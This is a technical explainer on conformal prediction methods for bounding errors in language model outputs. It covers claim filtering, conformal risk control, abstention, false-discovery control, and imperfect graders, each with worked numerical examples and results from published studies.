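Suppose an answer about Lincoln makes four claims: he was the 16th president (score 0.9, true), he practiced law (0.7, true), he was born in Idaho (0.6, false), and he held a patent (0.4, true). A threshold of 0.5 keeps the false claim about Idaho. The lowest safe threshold is just above 0.6, which deletes it.

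For claims, step 3 finds the highest score among the false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, write the value in this form and set it to minus infinity when an answer has no false claim. The patent claim is true, but it scores lower than the false one, so any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the patent claim.

The lowest safe threshold is 0.6 if the filter deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, but there is no lowest one if the filter keeps claims whose score equals the threshold. From here on, the filter follows the first rule. Mohri and Hashimoto use the second and add tiny random numbers to the scores to prevent ties.

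### Setting a threshold from nine answers

Suppose the calibration set has nine answers, including the one about Lincoln. Two of the answers have no false claims. In the other seven, the highest score given to a false claim is 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85, respectively. The sorted list of nine values therefore starts with two entries of minus infinity, one for each answer with no false claims.

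With α = 0.2, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest value is 0.75. A new answer with claims scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 keeps its first two. With α = 0.3, the threshold drops to the seventh value, 0.60, and the answer keeps three claims. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.85 and only one claim remains. With α = 0.05, nine answers are too few, so the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes everything.

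For α = 0.2, the rank argument shows that the highest-scored false claim in the new answer has at least an 80% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. When it does, the filter deletes that claim and every other false claim, because the others score lower.

Each answer adds only one value to the list, however many claims it has, so labeling ten claims in each of fifty answers takes 500 judgments but gives a calibration set of 50. The value comes from the false claim with the highest confidence score. A scorer can therefore rank most claims well and still produce a high threshold if it gives a very high score to just one false claim in each of a fair number of answers.

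### What the theorem bounds

For exchangeable prompts and references, and an error level α of at least 1/(n+1), the theorem of Mohri and Hashimoto reads:

P(the reference entails the filtered output) ≥ 1 − α.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, restate the guarantee as a limit of α on the probability that the output retains any false claim. The guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average, including over any randomness in the scorer.

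The theorem also gives an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n+1) on the probability that the filtered answer is correct. This bound applies to filters whose successive outputs only get vaguer, provided that no two calibration answers have the same lowest safe threshold. In practice, ties occur because every answer with no false claims has a threshold of minus infinity. If 78% of a model's answers are already fully correct, a filter with a target of 70% will usually delete nothing and leave 78% of answers correct, well above the upper bound for a large calibration set.

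The loss is 1 if any retained claim is false and 0 otherwise, so a biography with one wrong date among twenty claims gets the same loss as one that is entirely wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only a set share of the retained claims to be true, but found little gain from it.

An empty output counts as correct under the theorem. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and the filter removed all of it. The user would have seen only a sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine. A system that gave this reply to every prompt would satisfy the theorem at any error level. Empty outputs can account for most of a good result. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-4o-mini on search questions, with passages from Wikipedia and a target of 95%. About 96%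 of the filtered outputs had no unsupported claim, but only about 10% of the filtered outputs had any claims, and the error rate among that 10% was far above 5%.

The theorem doesn't penalize omissions either. Filtering reduced GPT-4's biography of Zelma Wilson to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect," removing its descriptions of her work with solar energy, her own firm in California and several of her buildings.

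Deleting claims sometimes makes the remaining text misleading. One math problem is to find the sum of all integers x with |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. These are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 wrongly listed −7 and 7 and gave their sum as 0. The filter removed the statement that −7 and 7 are the solutions but kept the statement that their sum is 0, which is true as arithmetic but looks like the answer to the problem when it is the last line of a solution. The theorem doesn't count this as an error because it assumes that an output is factual exactly when each of its claims is. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) states this assumption explicitly before turning to steps that depend on one another.

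### Merging the claims back into prose

After filtering, GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into continuous text. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the reference entails this text exactly when it entails every merged claim, so merging must not add or remove claims.

The assumption saves a lot of labeling. Depending on the threshold, the Lincoln answer can produce five different outputs, from all four claims down to none. With the assumption, four labels are enough to find the lowest safe threshold, so a grader doesn't have to read each merged text. A developer who had every merged text graded wouldn't need the assumption, since the theorem holds for any procedure that makes the output progressively vaguer until it is empty.

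The merger can break the main guarantee only by adding a claim, since nobody has scored or judged that claim. If it leaves out a true claim, the user loses some information, but the other claims are still true.

Mohri and Hashimoto's examples show that GPT-4 added material when it merged the remaining claims. In a problem about i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 had simplified the middle term incorrectly, and the filter removed that step and the final answer. The merged text then contained a new line giving the sum as i + i⁻²⁵ + i. The line is correct and leaves the reader one step to do, but it wasn't in the original answer, and the merging prompt included an instruction not to do any additional reasoning. The biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian para-athlete, had a different defect. The filter deleted the claim that he had polio as a child, but the merged text still contained praise for his pursuing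 sports "despite his condition".

Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the separate claims alongside the merged prose, so that users can check one against the other. A plain list of the surviving claims would be less pleasant to read, but it would make the assumption unnecessary.

### A random scorer is also valid

As in the exam example, the guarantee doesn't require a good scorer. Suppose that every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and that the scorer assigns each claim a random number between 0 and 1. Both false claims score at or below a threshold t with probability t². With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, t² is about 0.9, so the threshold is about 0.95.

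The filter then keeps about 5% of all claims, and keeps true and false ones at the same rate. One in five retained claims is therefore false, as in the original answers. Still, 90% of the outputs contain no false claims, as the theorem requires, largely because 59% of the outputs contain no claims.

With a perfect scorer, the filter would keep all eight true claims in every answer and delete the two false ones. Both systems could have the same 90% guarantee, so someone who knows only the guarantee can't tell which one is in use.

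Mohri and Hashimoto compared five scorers:

| Scorer | Score of a claim |
|---|---|
| Random | A random number |
| Order | The number of claims that come after it in the answer |
| GPT-4 confidence | GPT-4's own rating between 0 and 1 |
| Frequency | How often the claim turns up in five new answers to the same prompt |
| Oracle | 1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false |

The random and order scorers are baselines. Scoring by order means cutting a fixed number of claims from the end of every answer. The oracle needs labels that aren't available when the system runs, so it only shows the best possible result.

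GPT-4 rates its confidence in each claim as it splits the answer. The prompt describes a 1 as an obvious fact, such as the earth being round, and a 0 as something very obscure, such as a little-known person's birthday. A true but obscure birthday should therefore get a low score, so the rating measures how widely known a fact is as well as how likely it is to be true.

For the frequency score, GPT-4 writes five more answers with its usual randomness, then checks whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The confidence rating breaks ties. This scorer relies on errors varying between answers. On prompts like those in the patchy world, where the model makes the same mistake on every run, a false claim gets the highest possible score.

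### Results on 150 prompts in 2024

The experiments used the winter 2023–24 version of GPT-4 to write the answers and to do the splitting and merging. Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore, a benchmark of short biographies in which each input is a person; Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches; and MATH, a set of math problems.

They labeled all the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd workers. They used Google to check their judgments and finished the labeling before running any experiment. They labeled each claim factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and the resulting guarantee counts the first two as correct. Opinions could therefore stay in the text without any support, and true claims that they could not verify counted as errors.

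To check the theorem, they split each set of 50 randomly into halves, set the threshold on one half and measured the share of fully correct outputs on the other. Over 1,000 splits, the average share stayed close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits.

That is roughly what we would expect from chance. With 25 calibration prompts and 25 test prompts, the expected standard deviation is about 0.11 for α = 0.2 and 0.07 for α = 0.1. Mohri and Hashimoto expect the variation to vanish as the calibration set grows, but at α = 0.2 about half of the variance comes from measuring on only 25 test prompts, and a larger calibration set would not reduce that half.

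To see how much text survives, they calibrated on all prompts but one and filtered the answer to the remaining one, for each prompt in turn. They found the results of the frequency score particularly promising:

| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Gain from filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 55 points | about half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | a little over 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
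| Math problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 15 points | about 10% |

The share of biographies that were fully correct thus rose from roughly 25% to 80%. The paper's introduction gives the starting share as 30% and the gain on math problems as 20 points. At α = 0.2, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it did more than keep easy answers whole and reject hard ones.

Fifty prompts are too few for these rates to be precise. A rate of 80% means 40 biographies out of 50, with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) also note that the test covers few people, and they use a larger set of biographies in their own experiments.

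### Retention in later tests

Later tests usually kept less of the text. Cherian and colleagues applied the filter and its frequency score to several thousand medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. At a 90% target, the filter kept about 24% of the claims on average. It deleted nearly the whole answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. They raised average retention to 39% by learning a better combination of scores. They also collected biographical answers about 8,516 people from Wikipedia, but the scores were so weakly related to the truth there that their main experiment allowed up to three false claims per output.

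The two studies by Rehman and Yeh from autumn 2026 apply the same filtering rule to systems that search Wikipedia before they answer. The first tested GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the model and dataset, the filter kept 20% to 60% of claims at a 90% target and 4% to 31% at a 95% target. The second study includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which decides whether to search again. That study's datasets include HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

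| Questions | GPT-6 Luna answers fully supported before filtering | Claims kept at 80% target | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 93% | 62% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 63% | 36% | 11% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 98% | 70% | 43% |

These figures don't form a trend with those of 2024, because the questions, graders and scorers all differ. They do show that a better model needs less filtering to meet a given target. When 85% of answers have no unsupported claims before filtering, an 80% target requires deleting almost nothing. For targets above the model's own success rate, the filter has to catch the remaining errors, and the number of claims deleted rises quickly.

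Part of the loss at 95% comes from the size of the calibration set. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. For a 95% target, the rank is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the threshold is the largest of the 30 values. One unsupported claim with a very high score then determines how much every user gets to read. This threshold delivers about 96.8% on average, which is above the target. Lowering the target to 92.5% reduces the rank to 29, which raises the share of claims kept on HotpotQA from 24% to 49%.

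The scorer seems to limit these systems more than the model that writes the answers does. With the same scorer, Llama 3.1 8B kept 60%, 34% and 56% of its claims on the three datasets at a 90% target, not far behind GPT-6 Luna, and at 95% it kept slightly more than Luna on two of them. (Each model labeled its own claims, so the comparison isn't clean.) In both studies, the scorer multiplies a passage's similarity to the claim by its similarity to a query, then takes the highest product over all passages. The query is the user's original question in the first study and the search query that found the passage in the second. This score probably reflects a claim's topic more than its truth, since a sentence that says Lincoln was born in Idaho closely resembles one that says he was born in Kentucky.

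Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested more direct scorers on systems that had a relevant source text. One approach had a language model rate each claim. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no judgments, and averaging several ratings helped, but larger models were not reliably better raters. The other approach used a small model, trained to recognize entailment, to judge whether the source text supported the claim. On biographies, the best version of this scorer matched or beat the language models' ratings with less than a hundredth of the computation. But at high targets, every scorer kept only a limited share of the true claims.

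## Conformal risk control: bounding an average loss

The claim filter counts a biography with one wrong date as a complete failure, which is one reason it deletes so much text at high targets. A developer might prefer to assign a small loss to a nearly correct answer and limit the average loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to do this. The method works for any loss with a known maximum, provided a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any answer.

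### The rule and why it works

Suppose the loss is the number of false claims that the filter keeps, divided by the number of claims in the original answer. It lies between 0 and 1. It can only fall as the threshold rises, because the filter deletes more claims while the denominator stays the same. If B is the largest possible loss, the rule is to choose the smallest threshold λ for which

n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

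The left side is the average loss over n+1 cases if the new case turns out as badly as possible.

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (sum of losses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the calibration losses may sum to at most 9. Suppose the developer is choosing among three thresholds, and the losses sum to 14.2 at 0.4, 9.5 at 0.5 and 8.6 at 0.6. The developer must choose 0.6, because it is the only threshold that meets the condition. At 0.5, the average calibration loss is 9.5/99, or 9.6%, but including a new case with the maximum loss of 1 raises the average to 10.5/100, or 10.5%.

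The proof compares this threshold with an imaginary one that the developer could choose if she also knew the new answer's loss at every threshold. The imaginary threshold is the smallest at which all 100 losses average at most 0.1. It doesn't depend on the order of the 100 cases, so by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at that threshold is at most 0.1. The real rule puts 1 in place of the unknown loss, so it never picks a lower threshold than the imaginary one. Since raising the threshold never raises a loss, the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most 0.1.

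The resulting guarantee is marginal:

E[loss on the new case] ≤ α.

For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the rule allows nine failures in 99 cases. That is the same as using the 90th smallest score as the threshold, so split conformal prediction is a special case of conformal risk control.

The rule also needs a strictest threshold whose loss never exceeds α, such as one that deletes the whole answer. It falls back on this threshold when there are too few calibration cases for any threshold to meet the condition. With more cases, the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), or 8% in the example with 99 cases, if the cases are independent and their losses don't tend to jump at the same thresholds.

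### Two systems with an average loss of 10%

The rule treats calibration losses that sum to 9 the same whether they come from 90 answers with a loss of 0.1 each or from nine answers with a loss of 1 each. The guarantee doesn't distinguish between these patterns either. If every answer a system gives makes ten claims and one of them is false, its expected loss is 10%. The expected loss is also 10% for a system in which one answer in ten is entirely false and the rest are entirely correct.

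The claim filter's guarantee with α = 0.1 limits the chance of any error to 10%. It would rule out the first system, which makes an error in every answer, and allow the second, which does so in only 10% of answers. This guarantee is also stronger than a 10% bound on the average loss. If at most 10% of answers contain an error, the average loss can't exceed 10%, because a correct answer has a loss of 0 and no answer has a loss above 1.

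A bound on the average loss gives only a weak bound on the chance of an error. An average loss of 10% implies only that at most 20% of answers have a loss of 50% or more, since a larger share would alone push the average above 10%. If answers contain up to ten claims, an answer with any error has a loss of at least 10%, so a developer would have to hold the average loss to 1% to guarantee that the chance of any error is at most 10%.

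As a compromise, the developer can choose a tolerable loss, say 0.2, and count an answer as a failure only if its loss is higher. This new loss is 0 or 1 and still monotone, so the same rule limits the chance that an answer's loss exceeds the tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this quantile risk control.

The language experiment in "Conformal Risk Control" used a graded loss on Natural Questions. The system, which dates from 2020, searches Wikipedia and extracts short passages as candidate answers, several hundred for each question. Calibration sets the minimum score a candidate needs to enter the prediction set. The loss is one minus the best F1 score between any answer in the set and any reference answer. F1 measures word overlap, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words, so it penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Adding candidates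 to the set cannot lower the best F1 score, so the loss is monotone.

With 2,500 calibration questions and α = 0.3, the loss on the remaining 1,110 questions averaged 0.2996 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose 0.3 because an answer with an F1 score of 0.7 is typically nearly correct. That doesn't fully justify the choice, because the guarantee applies to the average loss rather than to each answer. A system that matches the reference exactly on 70% of questions and shares no words with it on the other 30% also has an average F1 of 0.7.

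### When deleting more makes the loss larger

A person reading a filtered answer sees only the claims that the filter kept. The fraction of those claims that are false is therefore a more natural loss than the number of false claims kept divided by the original number of claims. If the filter cuts a ten-claim answer to a single false claim, the second loss is only 0.1, although everything the person reads is false.

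But the false share of retained claims isn't monotone in the threshold. Suppose an answer has two true claims, scored 0.4 and 0.9, and a false one scored 0.6. Before any deletion, the false share is 1/3. A threshold of 0.5 deletes a true claim and raises the share to 1/2. A threshold of 0.7 also deletes the false claim, and the share drops to 0. The last step of the proof fails because the new answer's loss may be larger at the real threshold than at the imaginary one, even though the real threshold is still at least as high.

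Angelopoulos and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with an artificial example that has many candidate thresholds. At the strictest one, the loss is always 0. At each of the others, the loss is 1 with probability p, independently for every threshold and every case. These lenient thresholds are all equally good, but if there are enough of them, one will have a low average loss on the calibration set by luck. The rule will choose that threshold, even though its expected loss on a new case is still p.

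Suppose there are nine calibration cases, 100 lenient thresholds, α = 0.2 and p = 0.5. The rule accepts a threshold with at most one loss among the nine cases. Each lenient threshold has only a 2% chance of passing, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 100 passes. The expected loss on a new case is therefore 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43, more than twice the target. With p close to 1 and enough thresholds, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to 1. A real filter would rarely behave like this, because similar thresholds, such as 0.50 and 0.51, delete almost the same claims and so have almost the same loss.

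One fix is to make the loss monotone by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. For the answer with three claims, the losses of 1/3, 1/2 and 0 become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The theorem applies to the new loss and keeps its average within α. The true loss is never larger than the new loss, so its average also stays within α.

This adjustment can make the loss much larger. If the false claim has the highest score of the three, deleting the true claims one at a time raises the false share from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 1, so the adjusted loss is 1 even before any claim is deleted. For that answer, the adjusted loss is the same as the claim filter's all-or-nothing loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the adjustment works well only when the loss is already close to monotone.

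### Two results from 2026 for losses that are not monotone

Both results leave the loss as it is and bound how far its average can exceed the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the bound on stability. If leaving a case out when choosing the threshold raises the loss on that case by at most β on average, the expected loss on a new case exceeds the target by at most β. A developer can compensate by aiming for α − β. For monotone losses, the original rule has β = 0, which recovers the 2022 theorem.

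In one of Angelopoulos's tests, a model marks the pixels of a medical image that it predicts are part of a polyp, and the loss is the share of marked pixels that are wrong. This corresponds to the share of retained claims that are false. With 500 calibration images, the estimated β was about 0.00007, so small that no correction is needed in practice. It would probably be larger for text, because deleting one claim from an answer with three can change the loss by a sixth or more, whereas an image has thousands of pixels and its loss changes smoothly with the threshold. He estimates β by resampling the calibration data and leaves a proof of the estimate's accuracy to future work.

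Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, need no such estimate. In their paper, from April 2026, the developer chooses among m thresholds fixed in advance, the cases are independent, and the strictest threshold has an average loss of at most α. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most

D(m, n) = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 thresholds and B = 1, the correction is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. A developer who wants an average loss of 10% and has 1,000 cases must aim for 4.4%. With fewer than about 320 cases, the correction alone exceeds 10%. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the excess for this rule shrinks no faster than √(ln(m)/n) in the worst case.

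Their analysis explains when the artificial example is harmful. With 19 calibration cases instead of nine, the expected loss for 100 lenient thresholds falls from 43% to 10%, below the 20% target. With 1,000 lenient thresholds and the same 19 cases, it rises to 45%. Each lenient threshold is less likely to pass by luck when there are more calibration cases, but the chance that at least one passes grows with the number of thresholds.

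The comparison used object detection in photographs, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target loss of 0.33. The uncorrected rule had an average loss close to the target, and its loss exceeded the target on about 48% of random splits. A method whose average loss equals the target should exceed it about half the time, so this is not a violation. Making the loss monotone cut the share to about 2% but increased the average number of detected objects from 5.1 to 12.6. Subtracting D(m, n) from the target cut the share to about 1%, with an average of 8.7 detected objects.

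The theorem doesn't seem to cover that last result. It requires the strictest threshold to have an average loss below the target, which the correction lowers to about 0.29, but the measured loss at that threshold was about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established this condition. A claim filter wouldn't have this problem, because deleting every claim brings the share of false claims to zero.

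### Abstention as a choice of loss

A system can also leave its answer unedited and decide only whether to give it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply the risk control rule to a loss that is 1 if the system answers and is wrong. The loss is 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, for example by saying "I don't know". Raising the threshold only turns answers into abstentions, so this loss is monotone. The guarantee is

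P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α.

Their preferred scorers measure how consistently the model answers. The model, a version of Gemini Pro from 2023, writes its most likely answer and then ten more with some randomness. The score is the number of those ten that match the first answer, and Gemini Pro itself judges the matches. A version that takes less compute asks the model for the number of matches in a single prompt and averages the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For comparison, they also use the log-probability the model assigns to its answer.

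One of the datasets, Temporal Sequences, has 4,000 questions about when a person could have visited a place, given sightings of them at other places. The answers can be long, so Gemini Pro again graded them by rating how similar each was to the reference. The table below shows the results on test questions, with 3,200 calibration questions and α = 0.1. The last column is the first rate divided by the share of questions answered.

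| Scorer | Answered and wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Expected match count (single prompt) | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

All three scorers meet the 10% target, as the theorem leads us to expect. The log-probability scorer does so by abstaining almost twice as often, and more than 10% of the answers it lets through are wrong.

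Very small calibration sets make the abstention rate erratic. With 15 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rule allows no wrong answers, and the single-prompt scorer abstained on about half of the test questions. With 20 calibration questions, the rule allows one wrong answer, and the scorer abstained on about 12%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried calibration-conditional versions with δ = 0.05, which need a wider margin. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, an exact binomial test accepts a threshold with at most four wrong answers, instead of the nine the marginal rule allows. With large calibration sets, the better of these versions performed about as well as the marginal rule.

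### Errors among the answers that users receive

A limit on "answered and wrong" bounds the error rate over all prompts, but a user who has received an answer wants to know the error rate among answers. If a system receives 1,000 prompts, answers 200 and gets 100 of those wrong, it has answered 10% of prompts wrongly, but half of its answers are wrong. In general, the error rate among answers can be as high as α divided by the share of prompts answered. With α = 10%, it can reach 20% if the system answers half of all prompts and 100% if it answers a tenth.

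If the scorer is uninformative, the rule can meet the bound without making the answers it gives more reliable. Suppose the model is wrong on half of all prompts and the scorer assigns random numbers. To reduce the share of prompts that are answered wrongly to 10%, the rule must withhold about 80% of the answers. It withholds right and wrong answers equally often, so half of those it gives are still wrong. With a good scorer, the rule withholds wrong answers first, and the remaining ones are more reliable.

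Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, the obvious remedy, produces an error rate that isn't monotone in the threshold, for the same reason as with claims. If two of ten answers are wrong and a stricter threshold withholds a correct one, the error rate rises from 2/10 to 2/9. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that an earlier method for this error rate uses a search that isn't guaranteed to find a valid threshold.

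Angelopoulos avoids the division by rewriting the target. The error rate among answers is at most α exactly when

P(answered and wrong) − α × P(answered) ≤ 0.

With α = 0.1, a wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong answer. His stability theorem applies to the average of this quantity. He tested this approach on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among the images it classified. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one.

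The correction needs care when a system abstains often. If the left side of the inequality exceeds zero by β, the error rate among answers can exceed α by β divided by the share of prompts answered. Angelopoulos states the bound without this division. For example, if β = 0.006 and the system answers 20% of prompts, the error rate among answers can exceed α by 3 percentage points instead of 0.6.

### Conformal Alignment and the batch it averages over

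Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, control errors among accepted outputs with a different method, which handles a whole batch of new prompts at once. "Alignment" in their title means only that an output meets some chosen criterion, such as agreement with a radiologist's report. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a scorer on some of the judged examples to predict whether an output is acceptable. Use the other n judged examples as the calibration set.
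2. For each new output, count the unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n+1. The result is the output's p-value, and a low p-value means that few bad outputs score so well.
3. Sort the p-values of the m new outputs. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and release the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false positives when testing many hypotheses. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, ten new outputs and α = 0.2, and the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.34. The fifth is below its limit of 0.10 (5 × 0.2 / 10), and all later ones are above theirs, so the system releases the first five outputs. An estimated 0.9 or so of the ten new outputs (10 × 0.09) would be unacceptable and still score at least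 as well as the fifth. That is 18% of the five released, within the 20% target. Releasing a sixth would raise the estimate to 1.5 out of six, or 25%.

The theorem bounds the false discovery rate:

E[unacceptable outputs released / outputs released] ≤ α,

where the fraction counts as zero if the system releases nothing. Each new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the rest of the batch.

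Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions in batches of 500, using two older models. They counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against a reference was at least 0.3. The average false discovery rate stayed within the target for both models. At a 5% target, the method released about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and almost nothing from OPT-13B, which got about half of them wrong.

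They also tried skipping calibration and releasing an answer whenever the model's estimated probability that it was correct was at least 1 − α. This exceeded the target error rate because the models were overconfident, and it also released fewer of the acceptable answers. In a test on chest X-rays, a report was acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched the radiologist's. Quach and colleagues had required all 14 to match, so a guarantee at the same percentage would be weaker here.

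The expectation averages over the calibration set and the batch, including batches in which the system releases nothing. A false discovery rate of 10% therefore allows a system to release nothing in 80% of batches and to be wrong in half of what it releases in the other 20%. For a batch of one, the fraction is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is then the same as for conformal abstention, which bounds errors per prompt rather than errors per answer. In large batches with a reasonably good scorer, empty selections are rare, and the guarantee comes close to bounding the error rate among the answers people receive.

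Processing prompts in batches also makes the decision on one answer depend on the others. The answer with a p-value of 0.09 passed because four others had lower p-values. If the other nine p-values had all been above 0.2, the system would have withheld the same answer with the same score.

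## When a text metric or another model grades the calibration answers

Every method so far takes the labels in the calibration set as given. The proofs would still hold if half of those labels were wrong, because the rank argument uses only the labels the grader assigned. The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − α, the grader would pass the output for the new prompt. If the grader is a word-overlap score or a language model, passing can be quite different from being correct.

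### From the grader's verdict to the true error rate

Call an output a miss if it contains an error and the grader passes it anyway. Every other output with an error is one that the grader fails, and the guarantee limits all the outputs that the grader fails to a share α. So

P(output contains an error) ≤ α + P(miss).

The miss rate here is a share of all final outputs, after filtering at the threshold in use, so the grader's accuracy on single claims can't replace it. If each output keeps ten claims, and 2% of all kept claims are false ones that the grader passes, up to 20% of outputs can be misses.

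A developer can estimate the miss rate with an audit. Suppose the system has a 10% guarantee, and people recheck 300 final outputs and find six misses, or 2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate, from the binomial distribution, is about 4%. Adding this to the 10%, the developer can claim that at most about 14% of outputs contain an error, subject to the audit's 95% confidence. If the audit still found 2% misses, the bound would be about 6% with 100 outputs and about 2.5% with 3,000.

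If the guarantee is marginal, the 14% combines two slightly different quantities, because the 10% is an average over calibration sets while the audit examined only one threshold. A calibration-conditional guarantee matches the audit better. With δ = 0.05, both bounds apply to the system in use and hold together with at least 90% confidence.

People who recheck 300 outputs could count all the errors and bound the error rate directly, without a conformal guarantee. If they found 30 faulty outputs, the 95% upper bound would be about 13%. They could instead label 300 calibration answers, which would remove the miss term, but for a claim filter they would have to judge every claim in the original answers, not just the ones the filter kept. An automatic grader is most useful when calibration needs thousands of cases.

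A developer who wants a true error rate of 10% might set α to 6% to leave room for the grader's misses. The developer then needs a new audit, because a stricter threshold can create misses. If an output has two false claims and the grader catches only one, the output fails. If the stricter threshold deletes the claim that the grader caught, the output passes with the other false claim still in it, which is a miss.

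### Strict and lenient graders

The miss rate is zero if the admission function is conservative, meaning that it never accepts a bad answer. Any set without an acceptable answer then counts as a failure during calibration, because the function accepts nothing in it. The guarantee of Quach and colleagues therefore carries over to true acceptability in this case. Their example of a conservative function accepts only answers that match the reference word for word.

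The condition must hold for every answer, so a grader that is strict only on balance does not meet it. A grader that rejects 30% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones still misses some errors. The true error rate equals the share of outputs the grader fails, minus the share it fails wrongly, plus the share it passes wrongly. The two kinds of mistake therefore partly cancel, but nobody knows how far without measuring both. The ROUGE rule for summaries isn't conservative, because a summary that names the wrong winner of a race can share almost all its words with the reference.

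A grader that is too strict also makes the answer sets larger than necessary. Suppose half of a model's draws are acceptable, but the grader recognizes only 60% of the acceptable ones, so it accepts 30% of draws. If draws are independent, a set needs four draws to have at least a 90% chance of containing an acceptable answer, but seven to have at least a 90% chance of containing one the grader accepts. The set of seven contains an acceptable answer more than 99% of the time, but the user has to read almost twice as many answers.

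A strict grader can also make a target error rate impossible to achieve, because it rejects every draw for more prompts. If a model produces an acceptable answer within 20 draws for 90% of prompts, but the grader accepts at least one draw for only 75%, no α below 25% is achievable.

For claim filtering, a single wrong label can move the threshold. In the earlier example, the highest-scored false claim in each of nine calibration answers gave a threshold of 0.75 at α = 0.2, and the new answer had claims scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50.

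| Grader's labels | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.75 | 2 |
| In an answer with no false claims, a true claim scored 0.90 gets the label "false" | 0.85 | 1 |
| The false claim scored 0.85, the only one in its answer, gets the label "true" | 0.60 | 3 |

If the grader marks a true claim as false, the user loses a claim. The opposite error lets more text through, some of which may be wrong.

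### Labels that are wrong at random

Random grading errors often make conformal methods more cautious. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), using small photographs that about 50 people had each sorted into ten classes. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

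Wrong labels in the calibration data can push coverage above the target, because a good model usually gives them poor scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong and nearly all of those score beyond the threshold, a threshold that covers 90% of all the labels must cover 90/95, or about 95%, of the correct ones. Einbinder and colleagues prove, for one common score, that coverage stays at or above the target if the errors are spread evenly over the classes and the model ranks the classes in the right order.

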